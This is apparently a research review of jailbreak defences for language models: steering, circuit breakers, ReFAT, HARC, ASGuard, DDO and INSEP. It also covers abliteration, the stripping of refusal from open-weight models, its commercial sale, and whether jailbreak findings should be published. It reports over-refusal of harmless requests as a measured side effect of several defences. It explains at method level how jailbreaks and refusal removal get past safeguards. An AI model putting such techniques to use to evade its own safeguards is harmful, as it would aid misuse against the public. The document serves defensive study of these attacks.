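| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
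| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests but also two-thirds of the harmless ones, and its scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks fell by about half. It never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The feature may contribute to unrelated abilities, or holding it at a fixed level may disturb the model's activations.

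The system prompt stopped more of the multi-turn jailbreaks than steering did, with almost no loss of knowledge, but it was less effective on single-turn requests. It also led to more refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The model refused 55.2% of these with the system prompt and 45.6% when steered with the feature at 12. However, a system prompt requires no access to activations, so anyone proposing steering should show that it works better than a system prompt.

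The feature came from a single refusal with no jailbreak, so its effect on multi-turn attacks is a fair test of whether it transfers. O'Brien and colleagues did not design an attack against the steering.

Weak steering has fewer side effects but may do little to stop jailbreaks. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) tested adding a refusal direction at the last layer against a jailbreak that rewrites requests in the past tense. The attack success rate fell only from 51% to 46% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 38% to 34% on Gemma 2 9B, while refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed. The effect may have been small because no later layers remained to act on the change.

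A more selective approach is to steer only when another signal suggests that a prompt needs it. Activation capping does something similar for personas. Chua and colleagues tested CAST, which adds a refusal direction only when a prompt meets a condition. On Llama-3.1 8B, it reduced the average harm score under four jailbreaks only from 0.43 to 0.36 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 10.9% to 28.3%. However, their description of the set-up doesn't mention a condition, so the test may not show what selective steering can do.

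### From steering to training

Deng and colleagues propose steering the model's choice of words instead of its activations. At each step, they run the model normally, then with its safety heads amplified, and again with its continuation heads amplified. They combine the scores that the three runs give each possible next token:

z = z_normal + α(z_safety − z_continuation)

Suppose the normal run gives "Sure" a score of 5 and "Sorry" a score of 4. The safety run gives them 4 and 6, and the continuation run gives them 7 and 3. If α is 0.5, "Sure" falls to 3.5 and "Sorry" rises to 5.5, so the model begins with "Sorry".

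This triples the number of model runs per token. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to imitate the steered model's token probabilities, which needs only one run per token. They stopped each reply after 32 tokens in their evaluation, so they could miss replies that start with a refusal and become harmful later.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and others introduced circuit breakers in 2024, a training method that targets harmful replies regardless of the prompt that causes them. The training moves the activations associated with harmful content away from their original directions. This should prevent the model from continuing a harmful reply, though the model may produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

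Later tests of circuit breakers had mixed results. Park and colleagues included past-tense jailbreaks in the training data. On Llama-3.1 8B, circuit breakers reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 42% to zero, but the model then refused 84.8% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, up from 28.9%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate fell only from 51% to 47%.

Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers for the same two models and tested four other jailbreaks. On Llama, the average harm score fell from 0.43 to 0.12, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose by less than half a percentage point. On Qwen, the score fell only from 0.63 to 0.51, although the researchers trained that model for longer and tried other layers.

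The two groups disagree about the side effects on Llama, but they used different training data and harmless prompts. Neither comparison included an attack designed to defeat circuit breakers, although Chua and colleagues note that multi-turn jailbreaks can get past even strong defences that change a model's internal representations.

### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Another approach is to train the model on the assumption that a jailbreak will remove its refusal signal. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called ReFAT.

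Researchers first tested whether jailbreaks depend on lowering the refusal signal. They took successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its average on the requests without a jailbreak. This greatly reduced the success of all four types of attack.

The experiment nearly meets the restoration test, but the attack success rates do not cover harmless questions in the same jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism. That conclusion seems too strong because Chua and colleagues found an active refusal signal under PAIR.

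ReFAT simulates the loss of the signal during training. On a random share of the harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations while still training the model to refuse. In simplified form, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

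averaged over the training examples, where p is the probability of removing the direction. The last part trains the model to keep answering harmless requests, with its activations intact. Because training changes the model's activations, Yu and colleagues recalculated the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

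The training data contained 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless XSTest questions. A control model received ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from the original model, the control model and the ReFAT model, in that order. The last row gives the results when the researchers removed the refusal direction directly.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
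|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 / 4.9 / 7.6 | 41.1 / 13.5 / 5.8 | 28.7 / 5.1 / 5.2 |
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Human-written | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Direction removed | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |

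Simulating the loss helped much more than ordinary refusal training against GCG, PAIR and direct removal. Against human-written jailbreaks on Gemma, it added nothing to the reduction from ordinary refusal training.

MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point. The share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and hardly changed on the other two models. But the models had trained on other XSTest questions, so false refusals might be more common on unfamiliar prompts.

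ReFAT also takes relatively little compute, with about 1.5 forward runs of the model per training step, compared with 2,566 for a method that searches for new GCG suffixes during training. Two other methods, which search for harmful changes to the activations or token inputs, use 11. Both did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama, but much worse when the researchers removed the refusal direction.

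The four jailbreaks are a reasonable test of transfer, because ReFAT simulates an internal change instead of training on these attacks. GCG and PAIR also use the target model to search for prompts that work on it, but neither is designed around how ReFAT changed the model. Removing the refusal direction is, but ReFAT trained the model to withstand exactly that. A harder test would target whatever the model uses in place of that direction, such as another of the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

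Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. They compared the direction with 99 random ones, which is weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions because an optimiser could find changes much worse than any of those.

Some GCG suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama by making it reply in Italian or very informal English. The harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were quite different from these replies, which may explain the failures, and Yu and colleagues suggest using a wider range of language. When they removed the refusal direction, the trained model sometimes began in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused, so it had learned to refuse even after an opening that would normally lead to a harmful answer.

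### Training both signals together

ReFAT teaches a model to manage without one signal, while HARC tries to make both the harmfulness and refusal signals active whenever a request is harmful. The idea is that a jailbreak would then have to suppress both. Chua and colleagues score each signal by its cosine similarity with the relevant direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = max(0, m − harmfulness score) + max(0, m − refusal score)

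where m is a target of 0.5. If the harmfulness score is 0.6 and the refusal score is 0.1, the first part contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.4, so training raises the refusal score. For a harmless request, the loss penalises either score if it is above zero.

HARC applies the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed at those positions. This could help with jailbreaks that hide the harm until the model starts writing. Another part of the training rewards written refusals of harmful requests, and a heavily weighted KL term keeps the model's word choices on harmless requests close to the original model's.

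The formula rewards the two signals separately, so any link between them develops indirectly, as the weights change and the researchers recalculate the directions. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but this doesn't prove that activating one would trigger the other.

The researchers tested PAIR, persuasion, DeepInception and CodeAttack, and checked that the training data did not contain the test prompts. They report attack success rates, but these are average ratings from a judge, rescaled from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for full compliance. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies complied fully and the rest refused, or that all of them gave only general information with a warning.

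| Model | Average harm score | CodeAttack score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 66.8% → 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 71.4% → 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 0.69 → 0.24 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 79.3% → 79.5% |
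| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.44 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 79.8% → 78.5% |

In this study, XSTest and CoCoNot measure wrongful refusals. On the smaller models, HARC greatly reduced harmful answers with only minor side effects, and usually reduced wrongful refusals as well. On the larger models, wrongful refusals increased on both tests. Qwen2.5 72B refused more than five times as many CoCoNot prompts as before, although Chua and colleagues describe wrongful refusals on the larger models as close to the original level.

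The researchers removed parts of the training in turn to see which mattered. Training with only written refusals and the KL term gave an average score on three of the jailbreaks of 0.23 for Llama 8B and 0.40 for Qwen 7B. Adding the loss on both signals reduced these scores to 0.12 and 0.17, so raising the signals seems to account for part of the benefit.

Training on signals in the prompt alone protected Llama against jailbreaks as well as training on signals in both the prompt and the reply, and it protected Qwen slightly better. Including the reply mainly reduced wrongful refusals, which is surprising because Chua and colleagues had added it to catch harm that the prompt did not reveal.

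CodeAttack remained the hardest jailbreak to defend against on all four models, possibly because its prompts activate neither direction strongly enough for training to build on. Adding preference training after HARC cut CodeAttack's score to 0.06 on Llama 8B but raised wrongful refusals on CoCoNot to 19.5%. On Qwen 7B, the combination gave a worse average result across the four jailbreaks than HARC alone.

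Chua and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they say such tests are necessary before making strong claims about deployment. They also left out adversarial suffixes. An attacker who knew about HARC might use code or another format to keep both signals low, since the training cannot easily strengthen a signal that is almost absent.

### Repairing the heads behind one jailbreak

ASGuard tries to repair the part of a model that a particular jailbreak exploits. The main jailbreak it addresses rewords a harmful request as a question about how people did the same thing in the past. Park and colleagues compared requests that a model answered only when they were phrased in the past tense with requests that it refused in both tenses, and looked for attention heads that mattered only when the jailbreak worked.

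Switching these heads off in Llama-3.1 8B cut the attack success rate from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads cut it by only about one or two percentage points. Simple classifiers using some heads' outputs could also tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy. Park and colleagues infer that the heads make the model treat the request as a historical question, which bypasses refusal without hiding the harm. That is plausible, but these experiments do not show that the harmfulness signal remains active.

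ASGuard first learns a multiplier for each number in the selected heads' outputs, keeping the model's weights fixed, so that the model refuses past-tense jailbreaks. It then trains the weights to refuse with those multipliers in place, and removes the multipliers afterwards. The aim is to teach the model to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

| Model | Past-tense jailbreaks that succeeded | Difficult harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
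|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2% → 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2% → 72.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5% → 60.6% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, but refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply, in Qwen's case from about one in eight to seven in ten. This makes it difficult to accept Park and colleagues' claim that ASGuard minimises such refusals. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Training and the main test both used past-tense versions of JailbreakBench requests, so some of the improvement may be specific to those requests.

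The researchers also applied ASGuard to two other jailbreaks on Llama. The success rate of GCG fell from 15% to 1%, and the success rate of LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic, fell from 30% to 13%. They separately report success rates of 1% and 15% for these attacks as evidence that ASGuard works on jailbreaks the model hasn't trained on. But their appendix describes training data and settings for both attacks, so it is unclear whether the model had already trained on them.

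When Park and colleagues repeated their search on the repaired Llama model, it no longer identified ten of the original heads. It still identified one, along with two others that had previously been active whether or not the jailbreak worked. The past-tense jailbreaks that still succeed may therefore use a partly different route through the model. An attacker who knew about the repair could search for wordings that exploit this route, but the main tests did not include such an attack.

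## Removing refusal from open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can remove the protection of safety training by permanently altering the weights so that the model no longer expresses its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 to study refusal. By 2026 the practice was widespread, and at least one company was selling access to the altered models.

### From experiment to product

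According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a 2024 blog post popularised the method as "abliteration". The name blends "ablation" and "obliteration" (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*).

In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face, a site where people share open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). They outnumbered models on the site that had lost their safeguards in other ways. Abliteration used to require an expert, but automated tools can now do it in minutes. The head of one AI security company told NPR that a $400 laptop was enough.

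The count measures uploads, not use, and some uploads may be versions of the same original model. People run these models on their own computers, where the original developers cannot monitor them, so the evidence of use is mostly anecdotal. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate uses. It also reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack.

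At the end of August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto released a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of its safeguards removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the startup, founded in 2025, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The startup says its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Customers use the model through a browser or a programming interface, so they don't need the hardware to run a large model or the skill to alter one.

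The company presents the service as a tool for security testing. According to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, a co-founder says defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". Security testers need to reproduce attacks, and ordinary models sometimes refuse to help them. But the service had no robust identity checks, which made it hard to limit access to defenders. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said it was alarming to see American companies sell dangerous capabilities without regulation.

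### Willingness without new knowledge

Removing refusal makes a model more willing to answer, but not more capable. According to Hadley, a model's capability limits how much help it can give, and its safeguards determine how much of that help it offers. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, sent harmful requests to 27 models, once each and without jailbreaks. Two models whose safeguards had already been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the replies were full refusals.

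These compliance rates don't measure the quality of the answers. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The paper also cites work in which altered coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but model size limited how often they succeeded.

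Removing refusal matters more as models become more capable. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the difference in harmful compliance between models with and without safeguards often grows with model size, including among Llama 3 models. According to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR, open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Side effects on unrelated tasks

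The startup claims on its website that removing refusal leaves reasoning, coding and other abilities unchanged. Earlier experiments had found small losses on TruthfulQA and, in one older model, less accurate moral judgements. Those tests cover topics close to the ones that models refuse to discuss, so Fafuła chose a task that models would have no reason to refuse.

He asked original and altered versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week. The models made 21,600 predictions from identical evidence, and the original versions never refused. The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. None of the models showed any skill at prediction, so the alterations changed the models' inclination to predict a rise rather than their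 accuracy.

Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, but his other findings were exploratory. Removing refusal had no consistent effect on stated confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.008 in the altered Gemma model and rose by 0.109 in the altered Qwen model. This is one researcher's preprint on two model families, and the same person altered both models. It is still good reason to doubt that removal changes only refusal, and it suggests that standard ability tests can miss the other changes.

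Downloaded copies can also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to refusal. The altered Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its system prompt. Fafuła discarded the first results and reran the model with the original template.

Removing refusal requires access to the model's weights, so, as the law firm Akerman points out, it does not apply in the same way to closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a closed model normally has to find a jailbreak, and the developer can monitor attempts, block accounts or update the model.

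### Fine-tuning came first

People could remove safeguards by fine-tuning before anyone had identified a refusal direction. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, and examples of compliance can teach it to stop refusing. Hadley cites two results from 2023. In one, fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model. In the other, researchers spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%.

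The first case shows that a closed model can also be vulnerable if its developer sells fine-tuning. But the developer still controls the service and can inspect the training examples or test the model afterwards.

Abliteration made it easier to remove refusal because it needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Fine-tuning can do more, since the examples can teach the model information or skills it lacked. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms prefer to fine-tune existing models for their tests instead of using abliterated ones. People could already remove refusal by fine-tuning before the refusal direction was discovered, which limits how much of the present risk one can attribute to that discovery.

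### Ordinary safety training has not closed the gap

Some users of refusal-removal tools believe that newer models resist them better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases, using 972 harmful requests not used in the removal. After methods that remove refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After a method that does not depend on finding a direction, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above.

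Whether the newer model was more resistant also depended on the requests. In the Gemma pair, the overall increase in resistance to direction-based methods came from requests for malicious code, and the newer model was less resistant on the public test sets. The study ran the second method only once per model, so the individual comparisons are uncertain. But it gives developers no reason to assume that a model will resist removal of refusal just because it is newer.

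### Giving attackers a decoy

Most removal methods begin by estimating the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) proposes a defence, DDO, that corrupts this estimate.

DDO changes a few neurons in the model's MLPs that normally contribute little. When the refusal signal is present, these neurons add a large decoy signal in a direction perpendicular to it. The decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so harmful requests activate it strongly and harmless ones hardly at all. Someone who compares the model's activations on the two kinds of request therefore finds mostly the decoy.

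Suppose harmful and harmless requests normally differ by 2 units along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 10 units along a perpendicular direction. The measured difference is then (2, 10), which has length 10.2. Its cosine similarity with the real refusal direction is 2/10.2, or about 0.20, so the estimated direction lies almost entirely along the decoy direction.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this relationship:

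overlap ≤ R / S

Here R is the strength of the refusal signal in the measured differences, and S is the strength of the weakest direction the attacker removes. The overlap is 1 if the attacker's directions include a real refusal direction and 0 if they are all perpendicular to refusal. In the example, R is 2 and S is 10.2. A stronger decoy raises S and lowers the limit.

The proof covers only the overlap between directions, so the experiments are better evidence of whether the model will refuse. Random perpendicular decoys reduced the success of standard removal on Llama-3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. The researchers therefore simulated removal and adjusted the decoys until the model behaved similarly before and after it. The optimisation also preserved refusals and kept ordinary answers close to the original model's.

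The full defence reduced the success rate of standard removal to 1.8%. The table compares it with circuit breakers, ReFAT and RepBend, another method that reshapes activations during training. The second column gives the results of a stronger automated attack on the weights, and the third gives the worst result when the attacker kept revising the estimate on the defended model.

| Defence on Llama-3 8B | Standard removal succeeds | Automated attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
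|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not given | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

DDO's result against the adaptive attack comes from a version with more varied decoys, so its row does not show a single model's performance. No defence in the table withstood every attack. ReFAT resisted the kind of removal used in its training but gave almost no protection against the automated attack.

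The main advantage of DDO is that it needs little compute. Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and leaves most of the weights unchanged, whereas the trained defences took between 1 and 15 hours. DDO also kept the success rate of standard refusal removal below 10% on models from five other families. However, protection weakened when the attacker removed many directions at once, and in one test the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 39%.

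DDO also reduced the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks, from 27.7% to 1.7% for GCG suffixes but only from 55.1% to 37.5% for PAIR, which rewords the request. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that suffixes suppress the same refusal signal that attackers target when they remove refusal, and that the decoy neurons partly restore it. They think PAIR gets past refusal by changing the meaning of the request. They did not test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the finding that suffixes depend more clearly on lowering the refusal signal than rewording does.

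### Longer refusals and hidden signals

Another defence spreads the refusal over more of the reply. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and two small Qwen2.5 models on longer refusals. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, removing the refusal direction then reduced refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in the original models. This result is plausible given Labunets's finding that varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions. But the test used the same kind of estimated direction that the defence was designed to resist, so a different method might remove refusal more effectively.

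Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to disguise the activations that lead to refusal by replacing them with random substitutes. He then adjusted the parts of the model that use them so that its behaviour should stay the same. After an attempt to remove refusal, Llama-3 8B's refusal score was only 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it. Gemma 2 9B's was 14.70 points higher, but with a greater loss of general ability.

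Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction. They measure how well that direction separates the two groups as

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m is a group's average projection and v is its variance. With averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.5, d is 4. If training moves the averages to 2.2 and 1.8, d falls to 0.16, and the difference in means contains little for an attacker to find. Shrinking all the activations would not help, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together.

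Training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. To satisfy both aims, it has to base refusal on something other than the separation along that direction.

The researchers compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four methods of removing refusal and a prefill attack. They scored each defence by multiplying three quantities: one minus the average harm, the lowest of three measures of answer quality, and the share of general knowledge the model kept. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP's average harm was 0.075, its lowest quality measure was 0.936, and the model lost no general knowledge, so INSEP scored 0.925 × 0.936, or about 0.87.

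The quality measures are useful because a broken model can look safe. One defence reduced harm on Llama-3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Truong's defence kept harm low on Qwen2.5 7B, but only 54% of the replies were coherent. Every defence except INSEP scored lower than no defence on at least one of the eight models. INSEP's average score was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuit breakers, the next best, and 0.47 for no defence.

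The comparison probably favours INSEP somewhat. Brugere and colleagues chose its training data after comparing options on these models, but ran the other methods with their published settings. INSEP is also the only one of the seven that trains against prefills. After the researchers tuned the other methods on Qwen2.5 7B, the best score among them rose to 0.76, much closer to INSEP's but still lower. They finished their tests before DDO appeared and did not try an attacker who optimises a new direction for the defended model.

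INSEP could also make a developer's own monitoring harder, because it removes the separation that monitors based on the refusal direction depend on. A harmfulness probe that uses another direction or token might still work, but Brugere and colleagues did not test one. The monitoring problem matters most for a company that publishes a model's weights and also runs the model as a service.

### What a determined fine-tuner can still do

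None of these results shows that a released model can resist fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks that DDO should withstand, and Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate threat. An attacker who trains the model doesn't need to find the refusal direction, because training can change whichever parts produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues did this with at most 400 examples.

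Developers have also trained models to resist fine-tuning, but that protection does not seem to extend to abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites tests on Llama-3.1 8B in which abliteration still succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests after such training, compared with 99% without it.

DDO has another practical limit, because Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get the original weights. A developer could use it before releasing a model, but adding it to a model that is already public would achieve little because anyone could alter an old copy instead.

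Removing refusal does not give a model knowledge it never acquired, so developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. NPR reports early research in which leaving out material on biological weapons reduced how often a model gave potentially harmful answers. Someone could try to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, but they would first need the information and enough expertise to recognise good examples.

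### Rules for models that cannot be recalled

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publishing a model's weights, and to report the results. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. He argues that if removal is easy and the model is very capable, the developer should consider a restricted release or none. He also wants companies that host models to check customers who run altered ones at scale. Such checks could cover a commercial service, but not someone using a private computer.

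Members of the US House of Representatives saw a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, and one member said afterward that the models were available on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026) notes in its version of the NPR report that the sites hosting them are not black markets.

The main federal proposals cover AI developers in general. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes one bill in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow or shut them down. The Next Web reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Such an order could stop a company's own service but could not delete copies of a model that others had already downloaded.

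*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. For open weights, a block after publication would come too late. The draft would also override state AI laws. A House discussion draft would freeze those laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so states might have little room to set their own rules for altered models.

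## Whether to publish explanations of jailbreaks

Researchers cannot take back a paper once it is published, or a model once people have downloaded it, so they have to decide before publishing whether explaining how jailbreaks work will help defenders more than attackers. They disagree about how much to release, and the answer depends partly on who has access to the models.

### One finding, two uses

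Locating a safety signal in a model can help both developers and attackers. Developers can monitor the signal for signs of an attack or train the model to keep it strong, while attackers can look for prompts that keep it low or remove it from a model whose weights are public.

Bosco and Srinivasan's work on models without attention shows how closely defense and attack are connected. They looked for the place in each type of network where they could estimate a usable refusal direction. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, strengthening that direction whenever a detector flagged a prompt cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 98.0% to 5.0%. Removing a direction carried over from a Llama model raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 10.5% to 44.0%. Their ethics statement calls the procedure "symmetric by construction" because a defender and an attacker need to find the same site.

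Reading a model's internal activations can also speed up the search for new jailbreaks. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) used such readings to cut the time per round of an automated search by up to 72%, with a similar success rate.

Barez and colleagues class this kind of exploitation as a current risk of interpretability research. They point out that an attacker who knows which features a monitor reads can write prompts that avoid activating them. Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield in a similar way.

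How much defenders gain is less clear. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania attended mostly by academic researchers, lists the role of interpretability in defending language models as an open question. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has tested one on real traffic, which partly answers the question. But those probes detect harmful requests or replies, and a developer can build one without knowing why any given jailbreak works.

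### The case for publishing

Arditi and colleagues made an influential version of this case in 2024. People already knew that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. Their method was simpler and could alter a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They accepted that it "marginally lowers the bar", but did not believe it substantially changed the risk of releasing model weights.

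Arditi and colleagues weighed this drawback against a benefit for policy. Anyone deciding whether to release a capable model needs to know how easily others can remove its refusals. They thought the risk of misuse might be fairly low in 2024 but could soon become significant, and they wanted a scientific consensus about the limits of safeguards to inform later decisions. Hadley's proposal that developers try to remove their own safeguards before a release depends on such research.

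In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) argues for openness more generally. He transferred refusal removal from one model to another, and in all eight pairs he tried, the second model's refusal rate fell from at least 92% to at most 14%. He acknowledges that others could use the technique to bypass safeguards, but believes that an open understanding of refusal is ultimately better for safety than "security by obscurity", which protects a system only while its workings stay secret.

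On one model, RWKV-6, Bosco and Srinivasan's detector flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests when they were placed inside a persona prompt. They published this failure because the prompt was already in wide use, and because other researchers who build on a defence need to know where it fails.

Bosco and Srinivasan's main reason for publishing the rest is less convincing. In the ethics statement, they describe a working defence for these newer architectures as the paper's main contribution. Elsewhere, they write that their steering only matches a simple rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires, so it adds no protection of its own. The clearer benefit is in detection. When they had only a few labelled prompts for a new model, a direction carried over from another model caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated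 from those few prompts alone, both at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Publication also lets other people find mistakes. Barez and colleagues give an example from research on how neural networks learn group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team published an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete. Explanations of jailbreaks need the same scrutiny. A developer who relied only on the original tests of JBShield would have overestimated how well it resists an attacker who knows about it.

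This record is somewhat one-sided, because researchers who judged a finding too dangerous to release left no ethics statement to quote. Authors also have an incentive to favor publishing, since academic careers depend on it.

### The case for holding some findings back

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to consider what harm a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour could do, and to withhold the analysis if the harm justifies it. They give no test for when withholding is justified. If the analysis reveals how a deployed model fails, they want researchers to work with the developer on a fix before publishing. They also reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research as a whole, because secrecy would prevent independent checks and could leave failures undiscovered.

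*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) raises a different concern, that a better understanding of neural networks would help people build more capable systems faster than it helped make them safe. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the post arose partly because some safety researchers saw the H3 model architecture as an example.

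Several of Hobbhahn and Chan's reasons for caution still apply to jailbreaks. Authors can't take a finding back once it is online, and most people who read machine learning papers are not mainly interested in safety. The effects of publication also vary widely from paper to paper, so if five minor papers did no harm, that is weak evidence that a major one will do none. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend deciding case by case, showing the riskiest work first to a few trusted people and organisations and publishing low-risk work widely.

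Their ranking of risks applies less well to jailbreaks. They expected detection methods such as probes to be among the safer things to publish, because these seldom lead to better ways of building a model. They may be right about the risk of advancing capabilities, but Collu and colleagues used the same kind of method to help an attack. A researcher therefore needs to ask which harm a paper might contribute to before calling it low-risk.

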